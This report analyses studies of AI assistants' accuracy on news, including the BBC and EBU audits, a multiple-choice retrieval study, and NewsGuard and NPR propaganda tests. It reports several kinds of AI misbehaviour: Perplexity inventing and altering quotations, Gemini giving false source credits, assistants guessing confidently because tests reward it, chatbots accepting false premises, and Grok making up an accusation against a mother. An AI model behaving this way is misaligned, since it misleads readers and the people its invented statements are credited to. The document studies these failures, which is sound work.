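On 29 May the BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike. Perplexity said that drivers' pay could fall from around £40,000 to £32,000. It included three supporting quotations, each with a citation to a BBC article, but none was genuine as presented.

Perplexity seems to have made up two of the quotations. In one, the trade union Unite calls the plan an "assault on wages and working conditions". In the other, a city council spokesperson says the council has "taken measures to support" the employees affected. The cited articles contain neither quotation, and the BBC could not find them anywhere else. The third was based on a real statement by Sharon Graham, Unite's general secretary, that her members could not accept cuts of up to £8,000, but Perplexity replaced most of her words.

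| What Graham said, according to the BBC article | What Perplexity put in quotation marks |
|---|---|
| "can't afford to have" | "cannot withstand" |
| "savage pay cuts" | "drastic pay reductions" |
| "with no mitigation" | "without any compensation" |

Changing "savage" to "drastic" only makes the wording duller. Changing "mitigation" to "compensation" is more serious, because compensation means a payment, while mitigation could be anything that softens the cut, such as phasing it in. A reader could conclude that Graham was asking for money. The invented council statement may be even worse. In it, one side in a labour dispute claims to have looked after its staff, and a reader has no reason to doubt that the council said so.

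This was a custom question, so the answer is not part of the 45%. Of the core answers, 1,053 contained direct quotations, and 128 of those (12%) had significant problems with the quotations. Those 128 are about 5% of all the core answers.

### How much of the 45% is Gemini

Gemini wrote a quarter of the answers and more than two fifths of the seriously faulty ones. The EBU gives each assistant's rate and number of answers, which is enough to recalculate the total without it:

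- Copilot: 37% of 675 answers is about 250
- ChatGPT: 36% of 678 answers is about 244
- Perplexity: 30% of 681 answers is about 204
- Together: 698 of 2,034 answers, or about 34%

Gemini had serious faults in 76% of its 675 answers, or 513 answers, and including them brings the overall rate back to 45%. Separate figures are therefore more informative. Three of the assistants had serious faults in about a third of their answers, and Gemini had them in about three quarters. Even a third is a lot, since nobody had chosen the questions for their difficulty.

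The 45% also combines faults that affect readers differently. For example, an accurate answer without a link doesn't misrepresent the news, even though the reader can't check it. Reuters' *New research shows, AI assistants make widespread errors about news* (2025) nevertheless reported that the assistants "misrepresent news content in nearly half their responses". An EBU figure closer to what Reuters described is that 15% of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy or misquotation. Misleading omissions and added opinions would raise that number, but the EBU does not give a combined figure.

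### The instruction to use the broadcaster's sources

Gemini's poor record on sourcing may be partly due to how the broadcasters worded their questions. Each began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see what the assistants did with their journalism. Raters did not penalize assistants for using other sources. Gemini often responded to the instruction by writing "according to" and the broadcaster's name, then linking to a different site or to nothing. Evaluators found incorrect or uncheckable credits of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed the instruction only in its wording. Few ordinary users would type such an instruction, so if the EBU is right, they would see fewer of these false credits.

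The instruction to use particular sources is a less convincing explanation for the 42% of Gemini's answers that had no link to a specific page. It seems unlikely to make an assistant give no sources, and the other three assistants did much better with the same instruction.

At least one error seems to have been caused by the instruction. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity about Musk's salute and told it to use GPB's website, 1tv.ge. Perplexity found nothing about the salute there and answered that, according to 1tv.ge, Musk had not made it. In other cases the instruction may have helped by steering an assistant towards reliable reporting. The organisers did not ask any of the questions without the instruction, which would have let them measure its effect.

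Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from their sites but removed the blocks for the test. When the blocks are in place, assistants have to answer without those pages, so everyday answers could be worse than the ones the journalists rated.

### Journalists as judges

All 271 raters worked for organisations with a stake in the result. Public broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Their journalists might well be strict, especially about a false statement credited to their own employer. As precautions, the organisers hid the assistants' names from the raters, gave everyone the same definitions and examples, and had a team at each broadcaster check the evidence for every significant issue. Hiding the names prevents raters from favouring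 one assistant over another, but it doesn't correct for a rater who is too strict with all four.

The raters may also have applied different standards. Across the 23 sets of answers, the share with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with significant accuracy problems from 8% to 40%. Language may explain some of this variation, since the assistants were more likely to provide links in English. But it can't explain the gap between the BBC and the German broadcaster DW, which both worked in English. According to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025), 53% of the answers to DW's questions had significant issues, compared with 37% at the BBC. The BBC's figure includes custom questions, and each set is small, so chance may account for part of the difference. The EBU accepts that inconsistent rating probably contributed to the variation, but it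 gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed about the same answer.

Neither study rated human journalism by the same criteria. A short news report can easily lack the context that a non-expert needs, so some of the broadcasters' own articles would presumably have failed too. The organisers could have tested this by mixing unlabelled human-written articles in with the AI answers. The EBU acknowledges that all media organisations make these types of errors and points out that they also correct them, but the studies don't show how much more often the assistants make them. The comparison hardly seems necessary for some errors, since it is difficult to imagine any of the 22 newsrooms reporting in late May 2025 that Francis was still pope.

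### The companies' replies

The companies said little in public about either study. In February 2025 OpenAI told the BBC that it helped users "discover quality content" and had worked with partners to make its citations more accurate. The BBC had also asked the other companies for comment. In October Reuters asked all four about the larger study, but the version of its story published by CGTN (2025) contains only earlier statements by the companies. Google had said that it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said that they were working on hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements produced by models. Perplexity had claimed 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its "Deep Research" modes.

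None of these statements disputes a particular finding. Perplexity's figure comes closest, but it describes a different product from the free default version the broadcasters tested.

### Fewer faults at the BBC

The fall from 51% to 45% does not measure progress, because the first figure comes from the BBC alone and the second from 22 broadcasters. The EBU therefore separately compared the BBC's own results, using 362 answers from December 2024 and 237 from 2025, including answers to custom questions. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%.

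If the answers are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on that 14-point fall is about 8 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall in significant accuracy issues, from 31% to 25%, is less certain because it is within the margin of error. Gemini improved most on accuracy, with significant issues falling from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. Problems with separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3% overall.

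The BBC had also changed the products it was testing. In 2024 it used ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro, Perplexity Pro and the standard version of Gemini, and in 2025 it used the free version of each. Companies generally keep their better features for paying customers, so this change probably made the later results look worse, and the products may have improved by more than 14 points. The choice of questions probably made the later results look better. The organisers had to settle the questions further in advance because they were coordinating so many broadcasters, so fewer questions were about developing stories, which are harder for assistants to handle. The published data don't show which effect was larger. BBC journalists found fewer serious faults in 2025, but the comparison can't show how much any one product had improved.

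The assistants also refused a smaller share of questions, down from about 3% in the BBC study to 0.5% (17 of 3,113) in the EBU study. Gemini made 12 of the 13 refusals in the BBC study, so most of the drop seems to come from a change in Gemini.

Refusing to answer is sometimes a failure too. Norway's NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, one of the country's biggest news stories, in which a small-town doctor was accused of abusing patients. Copilot refused to discuss it. But an assistant that always answers will also answer when it shouldn't. One BBC evaluator complained that Gemini had filled a gap in the facts with explanation, where a good journalist would have said what nobody yet knew. The studies didn't credit assistants for declining to answer, because the organisers removed refusals before calculating the error rates.

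The companies have since replaced all the models these studies tested. When the EBU published its results in October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but Gemini still used 2.5 Flash, the model the broadcasters had tested.

The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research "on a rolling basis", but neither it nor the BBC seems to have published another round by early October 2026. One obstacle is time, since the journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. The closest thing to a new round comes from Poland, where the readership research body Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented its own replication in January 2026. Markowska (2026) writes in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that the results were close to those from other countries.

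## Where in the process does the distortion arise?

The journalists in the BBC and EBU studies recorded what was wrong with an answer, but they could usually only infer why. An error can arise at either of two steps. A compression error happens while the software shortens a correct text, as when Apple's model turned the BBC's alert about Luigi Mangione into a claim that he had shot himself. A retrieval error happens earlier, when the software finds the wrong text and bases its answer on it. The assistant that blamed toxic emissions for the Harwick ruling never had the *Courier*'s report, so better summarizing would not have given it the judge's real reason.

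A reader can catch a compression error by comparing the summary with its source, but may still miss a retrieval error, because the answer may match the cited page exactly.

### Summaries of a text the model already has

Errors introduced in condensing an article were once very common. In 2020 Maynez and colleagues found that more than 30% of machine-written summaries contradicted the article or added something with no basis in it, according to *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026). Xia and colleagues found that 2.5% of the sentences in browser summaries contradicted the article. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second leaves out unsupported additions and counts sentences rather than whole summaries. If each sentence has a 2.5% chance of contradicting the article, a five-sentence summary has about a 12% chance of containing at least one contradiction.

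Such errors are hard to count. Researchers used to score a summary by its overlap with one written by a person, but Maynez and colleagues showed that this score did not track faithfulness to the article. Another method checks that the names in the summary also occur in the source. The false headline "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" would pass, because Mangione's name is in the BBC's alert. A stricter method checks whether the source supports each sentence. It should catch the Mangione headline, but because the result is only yes or no, it can rate a slightly loose paraphrase the same as a complete fabrication.

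Summaries that reword an article freely are even harder to check. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, uses two older collections of news summaries to test whether a model can spot unsupported claims. One has 400 items from CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the other has 1,250 one-sentence summaries that reword their articles much more freely. Matching words is an unreliable way to check these one-sentence summaries, so the checker has to work out what the article implies.

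Language models now often check AI summaries for errors. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) tests summaries of Arabic texts with and without a length limit. It uses seven models as judges, and six of them also write summaries for the test. A judge may miss mistakes that it is also prone to make.

### Two weeks of same-day news

An assistant asked about today's news has to find a report before it can summarize it. Between 9 and 22 February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested how well six assistants found reports. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services, which publish in English (for the US and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. These services have their own local journalists, so the Hindi articles were not translations of English ones.

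Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions a day for each service. Each question was about a specific detail, such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and had one right answer and four wrong ones. The wrong answers were the kind a careless reader might choose, such as a nearby number or the wrong speaker for a quotation. Every assistant answered all 2,100 questions from the 14 days with web search switched on, giving 12,600 answers in total.

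| Questions answered correctly | All six services | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |
| Average | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.3% |

These are high scores. On an earlier test built from English-language news quizzes, the best systems got roughly 60% right in 2022 and a little over 80% in 2024. GPT-5 still got about one in seven questions wrong, and Gemini 3 Flash about one in 22. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, which may have given it an advantage. The researchers think this added at most about one point to its score, but its lead over Grok 4 was smaller than that.

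The answer options helped all the assistants. On 6 April 2026 the researchers posed one day's questions both with and without options. Accuracy was 86.9% with them and 70 to 71% without them. The drop was about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4, 15 for GPT-5 and 22 for GPT-4o mini, which left the ranking unchanged. People who ask an assistant about the news don't supply five candidate answers, so the lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use, and it may still be too high because real questions are vaguer. The researchers could not arrange for people to take the same test in time, so it is not known how a person with a search engine would have scored.

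Few of the right answers came with a link to the BBC. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude and GPT-4o mini in none. The two Gemini models often cited redirect addresses, which hide the destination from an automated count. The differences may depend as much on which companies respect the BBC's blocks as on the quality of their search. Claude still got 90.4% of the questions right, so other pages must have carried most of the same facts, or enough of them to pick the right option.

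### What went wrong in 1,497 answers

Suzgun and colleagues sorted all 1,497 wrong answers into eight classes.

| Class of error | Number | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 581 | 38.8% | The search found nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 490 | 32.7% | The assistant found a source on the right topic with different details |
| Answer formatting | 137 | 9.2% | The assistant had the right information but gave a malformed answer |
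| Inference override | 123 | 8.2% | The model's own reasoning displaced what the source reported |
| Entity misbinding | 67 | 4.5% | The assistant attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation |
| Reading comprehension | 49 | 3.3% | The assistant had the right source and misread it |
| Temporal misalignment | 27 | 1.8% | The assistant confused dates or gave old information |
| Qualifier binding | 23 | 1.5% | The assistant lost a word such as "proposed" |

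Retrieval failure and source divergence make up 71.5% of the errors. The share rises to about 79% without the formatting errors, many of which would not have misled anyone. For example, GPT-5 submitted the answer letter for the Ministry of External Affairs but correctly explained that India's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat.

The error classes closest to errors of compression are entity misbinding, reading comprehension and qualifier binding. Together they account for 139 wrong answers, or about 1% of all the answers the assistants submitted. This suggests that the models read a page well, but it is weaker evidence of how well they write, because an assistant that picks one of five options has little opportunity to alter a quotation or drop a caveat. The invented and altered quotations in the EBU study appeared in answers several sentences long.

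Inference override falls between retrieval and compression, because the assistant has evidence but replaces it with a deduction. It made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and less than 10% of every other assistant's. For example, in a question about a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Gemini 3 Pro was asked when a town councillor had learned that his wife was safe. It added the reported length of the lockdown to its starting time and answered 15:30. The BBC had reported that he heard nothing until after 17:00.

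Three language models classified the errors. All three agreed on only 54.5% of them, two agreed on another 36.1%, and a fixed order of priority settled the remaining 141. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, especially for the small classes, but a few disputed cases could not erase the large lead of the two retrieval classes.

A retrieval error can be the model's fault rather than the search engine's, because the model writes the search queries and chooses which results to use. A bad query can therefore look the same in the table as a gap in the index. Many retrieval failures involved village-level incidents, local administration, or remarks by people whom few outlets had quoted, and only one or two good pages may exist for such stories.

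### Seven percent or ten percent

On 9 February 2026 the researchers asked, in Hindi, what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%. GPT-5 answered about 10% and cited the website sagarsandesh.in. English-language maritime sources generally put the share at 10 to 12%.

GPT-5 took the number from a source on the right subject, but that source gave a different figure from the report behind the question. Suzgun and colleagues call this source divergence and describe the results as "smart wrong" answers. Someone who compared GPT-5's answer with other maritime reports would have found plenty of agreement.

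Whether such an answer is wrong beyond the test depends on why the figures differ. They may cover different years or define a mariner differently, and the study does not establish which is the better estimate of India's share. The question also did not mention the BBC. A good answer could have given both figures with their sources and dates, but the test required a single choice. GPT-5's one-sentence reply would have misled a reader who had seen the BBC report and wanted to check it, because it gave no hint that sources disagree.

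The same thing happened in other languages. BBC Afrique reported that Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese woman whom slavers took to Florida, administered a land grant of about 2 hectares there from 1813. Grok 4's sources included both this grant and a later one of 350 acres, and it answered with the larger figure, about 141 hectares. In English, Gemini 3 Pro gave American tariff revenue for the previous year as $320 billion, but the BBC had reported $240 billion. Its sources included several estimates, one of them $240 billion a year, and it used the one whose wording seemed to fit best.

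Sometimes the multiple-choice format made an error worse when GPT-5's sources differed from the BBC's report. The BBC's Arabic service reported that floods had forced the authorities to evacuate about 180,000 people from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, but that was not among the options, so it chose 10,000, a number supported by neither the BBC nor the reports it had found. In an ordinary conversation it would presumably have answered 50,000, which a reader could at least have traced to a source.

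Hindi had the lowest accuracy for every assistant, and its average of 79.3% was almost 10 points below the next-lowest service. Hindi questions made up a sixth of the total but produced about 29% of the errors. The researchers attribute most of this to search, since the models write fluent Hindi. They say an assistant fails to find the Hindi report and answers from an English page on the same subject instead.

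The citations fit this account but are weak evidence for it. For Hindi questions, the assistants cited English Wikipedia most, with 3.1% of citations, while the leading Hindi-language outlet, Aaj Tak, had 2.2%. Both shares are small, and so is the difference. Every query also came from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust results to location, so a user in India might have got more Hindi pages. BBC Hindi also runs more local, transport and education stories, which the assistants handled badly in every language. Comparing stories on similar topics narrowed the gap but did not close it.

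### With search switched off

Disabling web search shows how much the assistants depend on retrieval. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated the US and Canada questions without it, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4's accuracy fell the most, by 46 percentage points, as its errors rose from fewer than one to about 12 in each day's 25 questions. GPT-5's fell the least, by 31 points.

Random guessing would have scored 20%, so the models got many questions right without seeing any of the day's news. They could often infer the answer from what they had learned about the people and places involved, or rule out some of the options. An assistant can therefore get a question right without having found the report, which is another reason to treat the 95% scores with caution.

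Without search, GPT-5 got about 60% of the Hindi questions right, roughly the same as in English. Search raised its score by about 15 points in Hindi and 31 in English. If the model's command of Hindi were the main problem, its score without search should also have been much lower in Hindi than in English. This suggests that most of the gap between the two languages arises when the assistants look for sources, though the mix of topics and the American servers may still explain part of it.

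### Questions with a mistake in them

The earlier questions were all based on true facts. Real users misremember names and mix up events, so the researchers took news stories from four days and planted one error, called a false premise, in each question. Each question now had six options, usually including one such as "Insufficient information to answer". An assistant could succeed by rejecting the premise or by finding the correct facts despite it.

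One question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. In fact, his father, the civil rights leader, had died. GPT-5 replied that Jesse Jackson Jr.'s birth name was Jesse Louis Jackson Jr. and cited his Wikipedia page. The reply was about the right man but didn't correct the error, which left the user believing that he was dead.

Four assistants took this test. On ordinary questions from the same days, they had scored between 88% and 96%.

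| Assistant | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Noticing the error in a question and answering correctly were partly separate skills. Grok 4 often found the right facts without commenting on the error. Claude frequently noted in its reasoning that something was wrong but still chose a wrong option. Claude's failure may be less harmful to readers if its written reply mentions the problem, since that gives them a reason to check. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and scored barely above the 17% expected from random guessing.

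Suzgun and colleagues also trace many of these failures to retrieval. An assistant that accepts the user's version of events will search for pages about that version and build an answer from whatever fits. In another question, the researchers kept the correct figure of 53% but named a different organisation as its publisher. A search for the number would have seemed to confirm the claim.

The percentages are a poor estimate of how often this happens in daily use. Each assistant answered only 100 of these questions, all in English. A gap as wide as the one between Grok 4 and GPT-5 is very unlikely to be chance, but the 9-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude could easily be. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions to be misleading, often with a tempting wrong option taken from the real article. People's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

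### The incentive to guess

An assistant whose search has failed could say that it didn't find the answer, but models often guess instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how models first learn from text and how companies test them afterwards.

In the first stage of training, a model learns which texts are probable. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid and false ones when a test set contains equal numbers of each. Because a model assigns a probability to every statement, anyone can use it as a sorter by setting a cut-off. They prove that its error rate when writing must satisfy

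error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the text it learned from. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so V/E is tiny, and this stage of training tends to make δ small too. A model with no means of telling a true birthday from a false one will sort about half of them wrongly. Doubling that gives an error rate near 100%.

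A model can learn spelling from patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. The researchers show that, under simplified assumptions, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong just after this stage should be at least as large as the share that appears only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The news is full of details like these, such as the date of the Harwick hearing.

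Searching the web for such details reduces the errors but doesn't remove the reason to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose an assistant has found no date for the hearing but estimates a 30% chance that March is right. Guessing March then earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer lost one point, the guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and admitting ignorance would be the better choice. In general, if a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t.

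Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Companies choose and adjust their models partly by such scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of its own models on a test of obscure facts:

| Result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
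| No answer | 1% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) takes up this argument and criticizes the companies' tests for not measuring what matters in a newsroom.

The study of BBC questions also did not separate false answers from admissions of not knowing. Its main multiple-choice test had no "I don't know" option, and its version without answer choices counted replies such as "I could not find" as incorrect. Some of the 29 to 30% of answers marked incorrect in that version may therefore have been honest admissions, which would not mislead anyone. A study of news answers would be more useful if it reported the two separately.

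Three of the four researchers behind the theory worked at OpenAI. Blaming the tests is convenient for an AI company, since the company decides how much weight to give them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another pressure on models. Companies also train them on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. Raters also tend to favour answers that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). That preference may help explain why assistants accept false premises, although none of these papers tested this on news.

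Researchers also disagree about whether language models can ever stop guessing. In 2024, Xu and colleagues offered a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid false answers by looking up a fixed set of facts and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims can be true, because such a system would leave most questions unanswered. For news, the practical question is how many answers a company is willing to give up to have fewer false ones.

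Newer models still guess too much, even when they are told the penalty for a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told the models how much credit they would get for declining to answer, which had the same effect as a penalty for errors. When the equivalent penalty was three points, a model should have answered only if it was at least 75% sure. All four models scored below zero, which means that more than a quarter of the answers each one gave were wrong.

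The researchers also tried a remedy in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. This reduced errors for all four models but also lowered their accuracy on the standard test, so a company that looked only at accuracy would have reason to reject it. The remedy would probably have done little for the question about merchant mariners, because an assistant that finds the same source twice will answer 10% both times.

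## Why do other tests give such different error rates?

Published failure rates for AI answers about the news range from about 4% to 94%. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate, on multiple-choice questions that Suzgun and colleagues asked in February 2026. Grok 3 had the highest, in a test that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran a year earlier. The companies released new models between the two tests, but the tasks were also very different. Gemini 3 Flash chose one of five answers, while Grok 3 had to identify an article from an excerpt and give its exact web address. Other researchers have used other tasks, and they also disagree about what counts as a failure and who should judge it.

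### Finding the right article

The Tow Center tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 and published the results the following month in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. It took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, chose an excerpt from each article, and asked every tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Researchers graded the 1,600 answers by hand. Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%.

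An answer that named the right article could still count as partially incorrect if its link was wrong. This substantially raised Grok 3's error rate, because 154 of its citations led to error pages, including some for articles it had correctly identified. Its 94% error rate therefore partly reflects bad links, and is a poor measure of how often it would have misreported what the articles said.

The researchers also expected the tools to say when they couldn't find an article, since some of the publishers block AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages). ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, identified more articles correctly than the free versions but also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they declined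 less often. Whether the paid versions were better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

The researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. The task was therefore possible, but the results can't show how much better Google is than the AI tools, because the researchers left out every excerpt that failed this test. They ran each query once and acknowledged that the task may not reflect how people normally use these tools.

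Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor at the University of Quebec at Montreal, set a more natural task. Throughout September 2025, he got his news only from seven chatbots. According to Futurism, he asked each one every day for the five most important news events in Québec, with a three-sentence summary of each and the exact web address of at least one article.

The chatbots gave Roy 839 links, of which 311 led to an article. Another 239 were incomplete and 140 didn't work. The remaining 149 or so were invented or led to something other than news, such as a government page. Of the 311 articles, only 142 fully matched the chatbot's summary. That is 46% of those articles, but 17% of all the links. Someone could honestly report Roy's result as a 54% or an 83% failure rate, although the higher figure would include accurate summaries with broken links.

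His examples also vary in seriousness. ChatGPT added a journalistic cliché to its summary of an incident north of Québec, writing that the incident had "reignited the debate" about rural road safety. The article mentioned no debate, and Roy knew of none. More seriously, Grok made up an accusation against the mother of a missing toddler, writing that she had abandoned the child beside a highway "in order to go on vacation", which no outlet had reported.

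### Questions about false claims

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat falsehoods that are already circulating. Some of its prompts are neutral, some assume the false claim is true, and some imitate a person who wants help spreading it. In its June 2024 audit, chatbots repeated Russian propaganda about a third of the time, according to The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*. Some chatbots cited sites that belonged to a Russian disinformation network but had names that sounded like American local newspapers, such as "Flagstaff Post".

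The trend in NewsGuard's results depends on whether non-answers count as failures. Of the 330 responses NewsGuard (2025) collected from 11 chatbots in June 2025, 94 gave false information, 38 didn't answer, and 198 refuted the false claim. NewsGuard counted both false answers and non-answers as failures. The ten chatbots it audited that August answered every prompt, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

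| NewsGuard's audits | June 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 28% | 35% |
| No answer | 12% | 0% |
| Total failures | 40% | 35% |
| False information, among prompts the chatbots answered | 32% | 35% |

False answers became more common while the total failure rate fell. The last row suggests that much of the increase came from chatbots answering prompts they would earlier have declined. NewsGuard used new false claims each time and tested one fewer chatbot in August, so the remaining 3-point difference may not reflect a real change.

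The headlines came from a comparison with August 2024, when 18% of answers were false. Axios explains that most chatbots then declined many questions about news and politics. Gemini's share of false answers rose from 7% to 17% over the year, while Claude's stayed the same. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) reported that chatbots give fake information in one in three answers. But NewsGuard built its prompts around false claims, so its rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions.

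In July 2026 NewsGuard ran a different version of the test with NPR, the American public radio network. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions about 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They put the questions to six chatbots with web access, and NPR compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact checks.

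For example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false narratives about three quarters of the time.

To count as a debunk, an answer had to correct the falsehood at the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed this standard when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than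 none but doubted that it excuses the paragraphs before it.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, using a narrower definition of failure. A chatbot failed only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, so an answer like Meta AI's did not count as a failure. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. By these rules, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

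A search engine passed if it returned one sound link, even if the reader had to pick it out from several bad ones. This generous rule makes the chatbots' lead more impressive. However, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the average failure rate for search. Unlike a list of links, a chatbot can also warn readers about a source. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

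These results look surprisingly good beside the EBU's finding of significant faults in 45% of answers. NPR took part in both studies, and 14 members of its editorial staff had reviewed answers for the EBU, according to NPR's *Global study on news integrity in AI assistants shows need for safeguards* (2025). But in the propaganda test, NPR checked only the gist and the central facts of each answer, so an altered quotation or a dead link would not have counted against it.

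They also look good compared with the false-premise test by Suzgun and colleagues, in which GPT-5 accepted 64% of the planted errors. One likely reason is that NewsGuard had already published on, or at least researched, well-known falsehoods, and other fact-checkers may have too. Suzgun and colleagues made up their errors for the test, so no web page existed to correct them. Wack's research supports this explanation. He found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources also appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

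British evidence points the same way. In February 2026 the fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. For instance, Grok misidentified a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as showing Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks. When Full Fact asked again after publication, some models gave corrected answers and cited its articles. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

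A single question also can't show how a chatbot behaves when the user persists. Jordaan (2026) reviews three audits on this subject for the World Association of News Publishers in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*. The researchers found that gradual, sympathetic or manipulated questioning could weaken the models' safeguards. A model might refuse harmful content at first, then inadvertently pass it on later in the conversation. Such a model could have done well in NPR's test, where researchers judged only its first reply.

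### Several faults in one score

Forum AI, an American startup, published the most alarming overall figure in May 2026, after asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 90% of the answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection".

Only about 36% of those answers contained a factual error. Another 54% failed without one, presumably mostly because of bias or the choice of sources. These problems can mislead readers too, but people agree less about them. Forum AI found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left when their answers were biased, and that Grok mostly leaned right. To measure such a lean, a grader first has to decide where the political middle is.

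The criterion for sources raises a similar problem. In 35% of answers about foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT. Citing such outlets is a bad sign if the chatbot relied on them for the facts of a war, but proper if it was reporting a government's claims. The figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison. NPR found that AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them.

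Forum AI used its own AI model as the grader, built with advice from experts in foreign affairs and geopolitics. Campbell Brown, its chief executive and a former head of news partnerships at Meta, said that the companies behind the chatbots were "essentially grading their own homework". She is right that outsiders should do the grading, though her company has an interest in saying so. An outside grader also needs checking, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data.

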